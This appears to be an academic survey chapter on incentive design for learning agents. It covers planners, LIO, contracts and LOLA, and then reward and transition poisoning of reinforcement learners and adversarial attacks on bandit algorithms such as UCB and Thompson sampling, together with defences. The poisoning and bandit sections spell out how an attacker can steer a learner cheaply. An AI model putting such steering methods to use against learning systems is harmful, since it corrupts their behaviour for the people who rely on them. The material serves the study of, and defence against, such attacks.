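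The price is zero exactly when $z$ is already a Nash equilibrium. The table shows the price for a stag hunt, in which cooperating means hunting together, and for the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Game | Other player | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting | Promise to a cooperator | Cooperating, with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | cooperates | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
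| Stag hunt | defects | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | cooperates | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | defects | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, the designer promises 1 to any hunter whose partner fails to turn up. Hunting is then never worse than playing safe and sometimes better, so both players hunt and the designer pays nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a cooperator gains 2 by defecting, so the designer has to pay each player 2 to cooperate, or 4 in total. The players' combined earnings from the game itself also rise by 4, from 2 to 6, so a designer who values their earnings as much as its own money only breaks even.

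The designer has to pay for cooperation because fines are not allowed. If the designer could fine defectors 2, cooperation would be weakly dominant in the prisoner's dilemma too, and nobody would pay the fine.

A promise the designer doesn't expect to pay can also tempt the agents to collude to collect it. In the server example, the two agents could agree to both choose the fast server and split the money. They would earn 13 and 3, a total of 16, compared with 10 for doing what the designer wants. Smaller promises avoid this problem. Promising 1 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2 is enough to make the intended choices dominant, and the most the agents could then earn by colluding is 8 in total, which is less than 10.

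The designer must also be able to see what the players do. If it wants them to randomise, for instance by flipping a coin to choose a server, it would need to inspect their programs, since a single choice doesn't reveal the probabilities behind it. Monderer and Tennenholtz avoid this with a device that coordinates the players' choices. When players have private information, zero-cost promises are impossible in general. If the designer would accept any of several outcomes, finding the cheapest promises is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. *Game Implementation* (2022) points out that the problem may not belong to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. An earlier proof that it does overlooked that the promised payments could be numbers too long to write down efficiently.

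### A planner that looks one step ahead

Monderer and Tennenholtz's players can understand a promise and reason about it, but a reinforcement learner only adjusts its policy in response to rewards, so a designer needs to predict how it will adjust. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, built a planner that makes this prediction. It observes the agents' actions and gives each agent an extra reward or punishment.

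Let $\theta_i$ be the parameters of agent $i$'s policy and φ the parameters of the planner's. Agent $i$ expects $V_i$ from the game and $V_i^{\varphi}$ from the planner. It learns by taking a small step uphill on the sum of the two:

$$\Delta\theta_i=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\big(V_i+V_i^{\varphi}\big).$$

The planner wants to maximise $V=\sum_i V_i$, the agents' total reward from the game. But $V$ doesn't depend directly on φ, so its derivative with respect to φ is zero and the planner gets no guidance from it. The planner therefore considers $V$ after the agents' next step. For small steps,

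$$V(\theta+\Delta\theta)\approx V(\theta)+\sum_i(\Delta\theta_i)^{T}\nabla_{\theta_i}V.$$

Now φ does matter, because it affects each $\Delta\theta_i$. Differentiating gives the planner's update,

$$\Delta\varphi=\eta_p\,\eta\sum_i\big(\nabla_\varphi\nabla_{\theta_i}V_i^{\varphi}\big)^{T}\nabla_{\theta_i}V,$$

with an optional penalty for large payments. The first factor measures how a change in the payments would redirect agent $i$'s learning, and the second measures how much the group would gain if agent $i$'s policy moved.

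In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating always lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. If the planner gives an agent an extra reward $u$ for cooperating, raising $u$ pushes the agent's next learning step towards cooperation. This benefits the group, so the planner's update raises $u$. Once $u$ passes 1, the agents start to cooperate more often.

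Baumann and his co-authors tested the planner on three two-player games. In all three, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. In the third game, chicken, an agent has a reason to defect against a cooperator but not against a defector. Both agents began by cooperating a quarter of the time. They played 4,000 episodes with the planner on, then another 4,000 with it off. The table shows the final probability that both cooperate, averaged over ten runs.

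| Game | Defecting on a cooperator | Cooperating with a defector | No planner | With planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 0 | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.5 | 2 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 0 | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation continued after the planner was switched off only in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. An agent in this game does better by cooperating if its partner cooperates more than half the time. Once the planner had brought both agents past that point, each agent's cooperation gave the other a reason to continue. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns an extra 1 however often the partner cooperates, so the agents went back to defecting. In chicken, the results after the switch-off varied widely between runs. The planner also had less room to raise the total reward in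 chicken, since without it one agent usually cooperated while the other defected, for a total of 5.44 out of a possible 6.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner's payments shrank towards zero during training. It rewarded cooperation at first, but once cooperation was common, it switched to punishing the rare defection because that required less intervention. The planner was still necessary even when it hardly ever intervened, because the prospect of punishment deterred defection.

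These results depend on how accurately the planner knows the agents' values. When it estimated them from sampled play instead of receiving them exactly, mutual cooperation fell to 61% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52% in chicken, but stayed at 96% in the stag hunt. Average payments at least quadrupled in all three games.

In another variant, the planner could only move reward from one agent to the other. This made little difference in chicken and lowered cooperation to 91% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, average cooperation fell to 69% with a standard deviation of 45 points, which is consistent with seven successful runs and three complete failures. Moving 1.5 from a player who stays safe to an abandoned hunter would make hunting strictly dominant, so the three failures look like a problem with the learning rather than a limit on what redistribution can do. Baumann and colleagues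 instead suggest that redistribution suits this game poorly because it can't make mutual defection less attractive.

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* also tested the planner on the harder Coin Game. Two agents, red and blue, move around a small grid and get 1 point for any coin they pick up, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. If both grab every coin they can, they average zero. Over five runs of 250,000 episodes, the planner produced some cooperation, but the amount varied widely and one agent ended up worse off than if both had been greedy. Perhaps the planner had rewarded agents for picking up coins in general instead of coins of their own colour.

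### Waiting to see how agents respond

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, let the agents take their learning step before judging the incentives. Their designer, MetaGrad, repeats three steps:

1. The agents play an episode under the current incentives φ, and each updates its policy from $\theta_i$ to $\hat\theta_i$.
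2. They play again with the updated policies.
3. The designer changes φ to improve the group's score in the new episode.

If $J$ is that score and ψ is the cost of the incentives, the designer follows the gradient

$$\sum_i\big(\nabla_\varphi\hat\theta_i\big)^{T}\nabla_{\hat\theta_i}J-\nabla_\varphi\psi.$$

The first factor is again the effect of the incentives on agent $i$'s learning. The second now comes from play after that change, whereas Baumann's planner relied on a forecast. The researchers also ran Baumann's method and found it numerically unstable outside matrix games.

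One test was the Escape Room. An agent gets 10 points for leaving through a door, but the door opens only while enough other agents hold a lever, and each of those loses 1 point. With five agents and two needed at the lever, the best score is about 26. Three agents escape for 30 points in total, the other two lose 1 each, and the designer pays those two slightly more than 1 each. MetaGrad reached this score, as well as the best score of about 40 with ten agents and five needed at the lever.

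A designer trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed that had been used to tune its settings. An ordinary learner credits its actions with the rewards that follow in the same episode, but an incentive takes effect only after the agents have learned from it, which may take many episodes.

In a simulated economy, agents gathered materials, traded them and built houses, while a designer set tax rates for seven income brackets and shared the revenue equally. The designer's score was total income multiplied by an index of equality. When the agents started untrained, MetaGrad scored higher than both an ordinary learning designer and the US federal tax rates.

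When the agents had already learned to work in an untaxed economy, however, MetaGrad's early gains didn't last. By episode 1,300 it was taxing the most skilled agents so heavily that everyone ended up with nearly the same income. The score peaked because the agents hadn't yet adjusted. They then worked less, and output hit its lowest point around episode 8,900. A designer that accounts for only one step of the agents' learning will miss such slow reactions. Output recovered after MetaGrad changed its tax policy, but real workers couldn't absorb a failed experiment as easily as simulated ones.

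### What the designer has to assume

MetaGrad treats the agents as gradient learners and uses their parameters, though a designer could instead use models fitted to their behaviour. If payments for cooperation stop once cooperation is common, an agent that plans further ahead than a gradient learner might gain by defecting occasionally so that the payments continue.

In *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020) have the designer adapt only to the history of outside events and ignore the agent's past responses. The agent then can't earn better terms later by misbehaving now, so its ordinary regret and its policy regret are the same.

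Their running example uses information instead of money. A drug company designs clinical trials, and a regulator approves a drug if the trial result makes it at least as likely to be good as bad. Suppose both believe that one drug in three is good. In the company's best trial, every good drug and half the bad ones pass. A drug that passes is good with probability exactly one half, so the regulator approves two thirds of all drugs. But if the regulator believes that only 30% are good, the probability falls to 46% and it approves none. Paying exactly 2 for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is just as fragile. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate is then indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so a small misjudgement of its payoffs could make it defect.

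Camara and colleagues handle this by having the designer forecast the next event and then choose the policy with the best worst case over all responses that are within ε of optimal for the agent. The designer's regret, compared with the best single policy in hindsight, has an upper bound of the form

$$O(\varepsilon)+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\big(O(\mathrm{CIR})+\text{forecasting error}+\text{approximation error}\big).$$

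Counterfactual internal regret (CIR) measures how far the agent falls short of fully using what it knows. The bound holds for any sequence of events, and it shrinks to zero over time if CIR does and the designer sets its parameters suitably. If the agent may know more than the designer, the bound has an extra term that may not shrink.

The designer has to assume something about the agent. Against an arbitrary reactive opponent, no designer can guarantee that its policy regret per round will vanish, because one early mistake could lead the opponent to act against the designer in every later round. Assuming that the agent has low CIR rules out this kind of permanent retaliation. An agent willing to sacrifice its own reward to hurt the designer doesn't satisfy this condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

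### Agents that pay each other

Often there is no central designer, and the agents have to pay each other. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, developed the method that MetaGrad later adapted. They call it LIO, for learning to incentivise others. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function with parameters $\varphi_i$, which decides how much to pay every other agent for what it does. Agent $j$ learns from its own reward plus whatever it receives:

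$$r_j^{\text{total}}=r_j+\sum_{i\ne j}r_{\varphi_i\to j}.$$

After agent $j$ has updated its policy to $\hat\theta_j$, everyone plays again. Agent $i$ then adjusts its payments by the gradient

$$\sum_{j\ne i}\big(\nabla_{\varphi_i}\hat\theta_j\big)^{T}\nabla_{\hat\theta_j}J_i,$$

less a cost for paying. The form is the same as MetaGrad's, but $J_i$ is agent $i$'s own reward from the environment. Nobody in the system is trying to help the group.

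In the Escape Room, groups of two and three agents came close to the best possible total rewards of 9 and 8, because the agent that escaped rewarded the others for holding the lever. Ordinary learners got negative totals. Learners that treated giving rewards as an additional action succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

The researchers also tested LIO in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone removes waste from a river. The game gives no reward for cleaning. One LIO agent became a full-time cleaner, while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their combined score came close to that of a single program controlling both agents. Ordinary learners also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

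The apple picker sometimes paid for useless actions. The researchers periodically paired it with scripted partners to see what it was paying for. In several tests before 40,000 episodes, it paid much more for removing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes it paid for misses too, probably because its regular partner no longer missed and it had forgotten the difference. A new partner could then have earned payments by missing on purpose.

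An agent can also use LIO to exploit another agent. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, two LIO agents learned to cooperate and got −1 each. But a LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner rewarded its partner for cooperating and defected itself. The partner got −3 from the game, compared with −2 if both had defected. A reward just over 1 is enough to make cooperating with a defector worthwhile, but it would leave the partner barely better off than if both had defected. LIO agents can't refuse rewards, and Yang and colleagues left open how to stop an agent from using its incentive function to exploit others.

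### Contracts that everyone must accept

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, gave agents the right to refuse. Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract, which is a rule for moving reward between agents according to the state and their actions. If all the others accept it, agent $i$'s reward becomes

$$R_i(s,a)+\tau_i(s,a),\qquad \sum_i\tau_i(s,a)=0,$$

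where $\tau_i$ is what the contract gives or takes. The contract can also include a payment for signing. If anyone refuses, they play the original game.

In the 5, 3, 1, 0 prisoner's dilemma, a contract that requires a defector to pay a cooperator 2.5 makes cooperation dominant. An agent that defects on a cooperator keeps 2.5 of its 5, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. An agent that cooperates with a defector gets 2.5 instead of 0, more than the 1 it would get by defecting. Since both agents cooperate, neither pays the other. The transfer exactly cancels the zero-sum part of the game and leaves the common part, in which both agents receive the same payoff.

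The general theorem says that if agents can propose any contract with large enough transfers, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total reward. (In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each strategy is a best response from every state onwards, which rules out empty threats.) The proof starts from the most that the proposer can get. If $W^*$ is the highest possible total and $V_j^0$ is what agent $j$ would get without a contract, then the proposer's value is at most

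$$W^*-\sum_{j\ne i}V_j^0,$$

because an agent offered less than $V_j^0$ would refuse. A contract that punishes every departure from the best joint plan, and charges each signer all of its gain, reaches this limit. The proposer wants the largest share it can get, so it picks a contract that makes the total as large as possible.

The proposer also takes the whole gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents get a total of 6 with a contract, and the other agent would get 1 without one. The proposer can charge 2 for signing and finish with 5, leaving the other agent with 1, although the coco value would give each of them 3. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't solve this, since the equilibria may then no longer maximise the total. A system designer could cap the transfers to make the split fairer, but this might reduce the total reward.

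The theorem assumes perfect enforcement. Agents can take any action, but they can't break a contract, because the environment transfers the reward automatically. This requires someone to observe the state and every agent's action, unless each agent's deviations can be identified from the next state. It also requires someone who can take reward away from an agent that has already earned it. If a defector could hide its action or keep its reward, the prisoner's dilemma would return. Voluntary gifts can't replace enforcement because, as Christoffersen and his co-authors note, they don't change the game's Nash equilibria.

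In experiments with two, four and eight agents, each contract had one adjustable number, such as the payment for each piece of waste removed in Cleanup. In another game, an ambulance losing 100 points per step got stuck behind slower cars losing 1 point per step, and it could offer to pay them to let it through. Standard learning algorithms found good contracts in the prisoner's dilemma but struggled in Cleanup with four or eight agents, probably because the agents settled on a contract before learning how to behave under it.

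Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. For the first nine tenths, the agents played under random contracts and learned what each was worth to them. For the rest, their behaviour in the game stayed fixed while they learned which contracts to propose and accept. In the more complex games, this method did at least as well as a central program controlling all the agents, except in a two-agent harvesting game where the agents had so much room that they barely affected each other. The researchers wrote the contract terms by hand, which requires someone who already understands what is going wrong between the agents.

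### Shaping another agent's learning without paying it

An agent can steer another's learning simply by how it plays. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a rule for this called LOLA, which inspired Baumann's planner. An ordinary agent 1 improves $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ as though agent 2 would stay the same. A LOLA agent improves $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)$, its return after agent 2 has taken a learning step $\Delta\theta_2=\eta\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$. With its own step size δ, its update is

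$$\Delta\theta_1=\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1+\delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\big)^{T}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2.$$

The first term is ordinary learning. In the second, $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$ measures how a change in agent 1's policy would redirect agent 2's learning, and $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$ measures how the resulting change in agent 2's policy would affect agent 1's expected return.

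Agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, and could remember the previous round. Two ordinary learners nearly always defected and averaged −1.98 per round. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and their play was consistent with tit for tat in 81% of cases. Each had learned to reward the other's cooperation by cooperating in later rounds, instead of by making a payment. This wouldn't work in a single round, because neither agent could reward the other later.

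LOLA also helped in repeated matching pennies, a game of pure conflict. Ordinary learners kept becoming predictable, while LOLA agents learned to choose heads or tails with equal probability in 99% of cases. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, compared with about half for ordinary learners. The LOLA agents' share fell to about 60% when they had to infer each other's parameters from behaviour.

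An agent that can shape its partner's learning has an advantage over one that can't. In the prisoner's dilemma, a LOLA agent scored −1.28, while the ordinary learner it played against scored −1.54. The ordinary learner still did better than it would have against another like itself (−1.99), but LOLA doesn't guarantee this, since its learning rule counts only the LOLA agent's own reward. Camara and colleagues describe a more one-sided case from earlier work on pricing, in which the buyer favours whichever action has worked best on average. The seller can then extract everything the buyer stands to gain, and the buyer sometimes pays more than the goods are worth to it.

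Foerster and colleagues tested whether a more sophisticated agent could exploit LOLA. This agent assumed that its partner used LOLA and differentiated through the partner's learning step. It scored −1.17 against a LOLA agent, worse than the −1.04 that LOLA agents scored against each other. The researchers did not test opponents that search for weaknesses without following a gradient, and they expected that such opponents might find some.

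## Changing a learner's rewards or surroundings to steer it

A teacher and an attacker who each want a learner to adopt a particular policy solve the same mathematical problem, whether they change its rewards or what happens after it acts. As Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) recount in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Zhang and Parkes studied the teacher's version in 2008 under the name policy teaching, with a principal who offers an agent incentives to influence its policy. Later work on reward poisoning put an attacker in the principal's place.

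### The cheapest change that works

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, assume that the attacker knows the original environment and has a target policy $\pi_\dagger$. Let $\rho(\pi,R)$ be the average reward per step that policy π earns under the reward function $R$. The attacker replaces $R$ with the nearest $\hat R$ that makes the target best by a margin ε:

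$$\min_{\hat R}\ \|\hat R-R\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho(\pi_\dagger,\hat R)\ge\rho(\pi,\hat R)+\varepsilon\ \text{ for every other policy }\pi.$$

The norm measures the size of the change. With $p=1$ it is the sum of the individual changes, with $p=2$ the Euclidean distance, and with $p=\infty$ the largest single change. An attacker wants to keep the change small to avoid detection, and a teacher who has to pay for the change also wants to keep it small.

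Suppose the can-collecting robot has one state and two actions. Searching earns 2 and waiting earns 1, and an attacker wants waiting to be better by a margin of 0.2. If the attacker adds $u$ to the reward for waiting and subtracts $v$ from the reward for searching, it needs $u+v\ge1.2$, because waiting starts 1 behind and must end 0.2 ahead. The smallest change under the Euclidean measure is $u=v=0.6$, which has a size of about 0.85 and makes waiting worth 1.6 and searching worth 1.4. A manager who wants to stop searching robots from tripping people would choose the same rewards as a rival who wants the cans.

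With many states, checking every policy is hopeless, since 100 states with two actions each allow about $10^{30}$ of them. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that it is enough to check the target's neighbours, which differ from it in a single state. There are only 100 of those. For a neighbour that takes action $a$ in state $s$, the necessary cut in reward is

$$\chi_\varepsilon(s,a)=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{\rho(\text{neighbour})-\rho(\pi_\dagger)+\varepsilon}{\mu(s)}\Big),$$

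where $\mu(s)$ is the fraction of time that the neighbour spends in $s$. The less often it goes there, the larger the cut has to be. A solution always exists, and its cost lies between two bounds:

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|\chi_\varepsilon\|_\infty\ \le\ \|\hat R-R\|_p\ \le\ \|\chi_\varepsilon\|_p.$$

Here α is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two state-action pairs. In the robot example, α is 1 and χ is 1.2 for searching, so the bounds are 0.6 and 1.2. The smallest attack that works has a size of exactly 0.6 when measured by its largest single change and exactly 1.2 when measured by the sum of its changes.

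### Changing what happens instead of what it pays

An attacker who can't change the rewards may be able to change the transitions. Steering the learner this way is harder than doing it through rewards, and sometimes impossible. For instance, if every action in every state gives the same reward, where the learner ends up doesn't affect its reward, so no change to the transitions can make one policy better than another.

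Where the attack does work, one way to carry it out is to find the state with the worst prospects under the target policy and reroute the unwanted actions towards it. Let $V(s)$ be the total reward, relative to the average, that a learner following the target policy collects from $s$ onwards. Let $B(s)$ be the expected $V$ of the next state, and let $D$ be the longest expected travel time between two states. The attacker must leave each transition at least a fraction δ of its original probability. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attack is possible if, for every action that needs discouraging,

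$$g(s,a)=R(s,\pi_\dagger(s))-R(s,a)+B(s)-V_{\min}-\delta\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min})\ \ge\ \varepsilon(1+D).$$

In words, the target action has to pay enough more, or lead to a state far enough above the worst one, for a detour to the worst state to be a real punishment. The cost is then at most $2\|\Lambda\|_p$, where

$$\Lambda(s,a)=\frac{\chi_0(s,a)+\varepsilon(1+D)}{\chi_0(s,a)+g(s,a)}$$

for those actions and zero for the rest. Any successful attack costs at least $\delta\alpha\|\chi_0\|_\infty/(2\|V\|_\infty)$. In a simulated chain of four states, the researchers could always poison the rewards, but for margins above 0.85 they couldn't succeed by changing the transitions.

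### Steering a learner while it learns

These attacks assume that the learner receives the altered environment whole and computes its best policy. A learner that explores for itself is no safer. If the attacker feeds it experience from the poisoned environment, it loses reward there whenever it departs from the target policy, so a learner with low regret can't depart from it often. Regret here compares the learner with the best policy in the poisoned environment, which is the target. Over $T$ steps,

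$$\mathbb{E}[\text{departures}]\ \le\ \frac{\mu_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}]+2\|V\|_\infty\big),$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest $\mu(s)$ for any neighbour.

The smallest change that steers a planner is a poor choice for steering a learner. If the attacker raises the robot's reward for waiting by 0.6, it has to add 0.6 on every step, because the robot keeps waiting. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore leave the target policy's rewards alone and cut only the others, which here means taking 1.2 off the reward for searching. Each search then adds at least 0.2 to the robot's regret, so if its regret over a million steps is 100, it searches at most 500 times on average. The attacker's changes total at most 600, compared with 600,000 for the first method, and the robot forgoes nearly a million in real reward. In simulations with UCRL, a learning algorithm with a regret guarantee,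 the attacker's average change per step likewise shrank towards zero only when it left the target policy's rewards and transitions unchanged.

A learner with lower regret is cheaper to steer. The standard guarantee of good performance is also the attacker's guarantee of success.

### Teaching any acceptable policy

A teacher often has no particular policy in mind and only wants to rule some actions out. Banihashem and colleagues call this admissible policy teaching. The teacher looks for a reward function under which every policy within ε of the best is admissible, and minimises

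$$\|\hat R-R\|_2-\lambda\,\rho(\pi,R),$$

where π is the worst policy, by the original rewards, that the learner might then choose. The factor λ sets how much the teacher cares about the learner's real performance.

Accepting more policies looks as though it should make the teacher's job easier. The cheapest change can indeed be smaller, but finding it is NP-hard, even if the teacher ignores performance. For any constant $p$ between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to tell problems with a solution of cost ξ or less from those whose cheapest solution costs more than

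$$\xi\,\sqrt{(|S|\cdot|A|)^{1-p}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Even a rough approximation is therefore out of reach in general. The number of admissible policies can grow exponentially with the number of states, and the teacher doesn't know which of them is cheapest to teach. The difficulty disappears if actions don't affect the next state, because the teacher can then solve each state separately, as in the robot example.

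Banihashem and colleagues also bounded the teacher's total loss Φ, which is the cost of the change plus λ times the performance the learner gives up. They did this for a slightly simpler problem in which the teacher settles on one admissible policy. If $\Delta_\rho$ is the gap in performance between the best policy and the best admissible one, then

$$\Big(\lambda+\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\Big)\Delta_\rho\ \le\ \Phi\ \le\ \Big(\lambda+\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}}\Big)\Delta_\rho+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S|\cdot|A|}.$$

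The bounds can be far apart. With λ = 1, γ = 0.9 and a state that some policy visits 1% of the time, one bound multiplies $\Delta_\rho$ by 1.05 and the other by at least 101.

Their practical method is a local search. It starts from the best admissible policy, forbids one of that policy's actions, finds the best policy that remains, and keeps it if the total is lower. In one test, a learner could reach goals worth 50, 10 and 5, and the teacher wanted to keep it away from the goal worth 50 because an attacker might hijack the action leading there. Teaching the best admissible policy gave a total of 14.96. The local search lowered the total to 3.82 by sending the learner to the goal worth 5, since making the goal worth 10 attractive enough would have taken larger changes. Even a well-meaning teacher may therefore steer a learner to a worse result than the safety rule requires, to avoid making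 larger changes.

### Hijacking bandit algorithms

The most precise results on how much an attacker must change rewards concern bandits. The attacker sees which arm the learner pulls and alters the reward before the learner receives it, aiming to make the learner pull a target arm in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) showed that a total change on the order of $\log T$ over $T$ rounds is enough against two standard algorithms, UCB and ε-greedy, which usually pulls the arm with the best average reward and sometimes picks at random. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) lowered the total against UCB to about $\sqrt{\log T}$ and proved the same for Thompson sampling.

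UCB pulls the arm with the highest index,

$$\hat\mu_a+3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average reward so far, $N_a$ the number of pulls and σ the noise in the rewards. The second term is a bonus that slowly brings the learner back to arms it has neglected. Zuo's attacker acts only when the learner pulls an arm other than the target. At the $n$-th such pull, it pushes that arm's average below the target's by $3\sigma e^n$, plus an allowance for estimation error. Ignoring the allowance, the bonus makes up for this only when $\log t$ exceeds $n e^{2n}$. That takes about 1,600 rounds after the first pull and about $10^{47}$ after the second. The number of pulls to correct grows like $\log\log T$, and the corrections add up to roughly $\sqrt{\log T}$.

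Zuo tested this attack over a million rounds with a target arm worth 0 on average, another arm worth 1, and σ = 1. The attack changed rewards by a total of 15.9 against UCB and 19.7 against Thompson sampling, while the attack by Jun and colleagues on UCB changed them by 241.7. The learner never pulled the better arm more than twice, so it lost about a million in reward.

An attacker can't do much better. Zuo proved that if the attacker changes the rewards by a total of less than $\Delta+0.22\,\sigma\sqrt{\log T}-1$ against UCB, where Δ is the better arm's advantage, then for long enough runs the learner pulls the better arm in more than 1 round in 26, with probability 0.9. Against ε-greedy, the total change must grow like $\log T$, because that algorithm tries each arm with probability $c/t$ in round $t$ whatever it has seen. This adds up to about $c\log T$ trials of each arm, and the attacker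 has to keep falsifying the rewards from them.

### Attacks that never watch the learner

Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, designed an attacker that steers a learner toward a target arm without seeing which arms it pulls. The attacker sets every arm's reward to 0 for a while, then sets the target arm's reward to 1 and the rest to 0, then stops. In their test, the arms had means of 0.9 and 0.8, and the second was the target. After the attacker corrupted the first 100 of 50,000 rounds, UCB and Thompson sampling almost never pulled the better arm in the remaining rounds.

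The damage to UCB lasts because the learner never goes back to the better arm. The first phase takes 34 rounds, so the learner pulls each arm about 17 times and sees only zeros. This version of UCB has a bonus of $\sqrt{\log T/N_a}$, which is $\sqrt{10.8/17}=0.80$ after 17 pulls. The better arm's average is zero, so its index stays at 0.80. The target's average settles near its true mean of 0.8, and its bonus keeps its index slightly higher. The learner therefore keeps pulling the target and never gets the unaltered rewards from the better arm that would correct its mistake.

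Xu and colleagues proved that such an attack exists for every low-regret algorithm that chooses arms using only their average rewards and pull counts. These algorithms treat the error in an average as random noise that shrinks with more pulls, so they don't account for deliberate bias.

EXP3, an algorithm designed for arbitrary sequences of rewards, resists this kind of attacker. It keeps regret measured on the corrupted rewards low, whatever those rewards are. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the attacker corrupts $C$ rounds, the total for any one arm and the learner's own total can each change by at most $C$, so the learner's regret on the true rewards is at most $2C$ more than its regret on the corrupted ones.

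But this argument fails if the attacker sees the choice first. It can then falsify the better arm's reward only in the few rounds when the learner pulls that arm, and the learner would see a poor reward whichever round it pulled the arm in. Ma and Zhou (2023) proved in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* that such an attacker can hijack any no-regret algorithm of EXP3's kind while changing the rewards by a total amount that becomes negligible relative to $T$. As in the matching game, randomising protects a learner only from an opponent who has to move before seeing the learner's choice.

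People who post fake reviews or click dishonestly on advertisements, two examples from Xu and colleagues, are probably more common than attackers who can intercept every reward. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) studies attackers who add invented data. In the example above, adding 20 invented rewards of zero for the better arm to the learner's records at the start would be enough to mislead UCB. Any system that learns its rewards from public ratings or stated preferences is vulnerable in principle, though the bandit theorems don't establish how much manipulation it would take to mislead one.

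### What a defence can recover

A low-regret learner soon stops trying arms that look bad, so an attacker has few rewards to falsify. Zuo uses an earlier result showing that if an algorithm has regret $\mathrm{REG}(T)$ without an attack, an attacker who sees its choices and has a budget of order $\mathrm{REG}(T)$ can make its regret grow in proportion to $T$.

Zuo's defence is to keep checking. The smoothed response pulls the arm with the best average most of the time and every other arm with a fixed probability $\rho=\varepsilon/K$, where $K$ is the number of arms. After $T$ rounds each arm has had at least about $\rho T$ pulls, so changes that add up to $C$ can shift its average by at most about $C/(\rho T)$. This goes to zero if $C$ grows more slowly than $T$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the learner then collects

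$$\mathrm{REW}\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{OPT}-o(T),$$

where OPT is what the best arm would have paid and $o(T)$ is a term that becomes negligible relative to $T$. A second defence, which makes an arm's probability rise smoothly with its average, has the same guarantee. Some permanent loss is unavoidable, since Zuo also shows that for every algorithm there is an attack with a negligible budget that keeps it a fixed fraction below OPT.

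The term $o(T)$ can still be large in practice. In Zuo's test, two arms gave a reward 50% and 20% of the time, and an attacker with a budget of 1,000 erased every win on the better arm. If the learner tries the arm that looks worse 5% of the time, the attacker's budget runs out after about 40,000 rounds, and the learner needs another 27,000 to correct its average. Over 100,000 rounds, it should earn about 61% of the reward from always pulling the better arm. A learner that explores 20% of the time recovers after about 17,000 rounds and earns 82%, though it keeps spending a fifth of its pulls on the worse arm.

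If the learner knows an upper limit $C$ on the attacker's budget, it can add $C/N_a$ to each arm's UCB index, where $N_a$ is the number of times it has pulled arm $a$. In Zuo's million-round test, doing so with a limit of 16 would have cut the worse arm's pulls from nearly every round to about 560. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues study algorithms that defend against attackers who see the learner's choice, with and without a known budget.

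A planner can use such a limit as well. The robot that sees rewards of 1.6 for waiting and 1.4 for searching might know that somebody could have moved them by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.85. If it waits with probability $x$, its reward is at least

$$1.6x+1.4(1-x)-0.85\sqrt{x^2+(1-x)^2}.$$

This is highest at about $x=0.58$, which guarantees 0.91, while always waiting guarantees only 0.75. Under the true rewards of 1 and 2, the mixture earns 1.42 and always waiting earns 1. If nobody had tampered with the rewards, the mixture would have earned 1.52 instead of 1.6. The protection gives up little reward here, but its reliability depends on how accurately the robot estimates how much an attacker can change.

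### Environments arranged for somebody else's benefit

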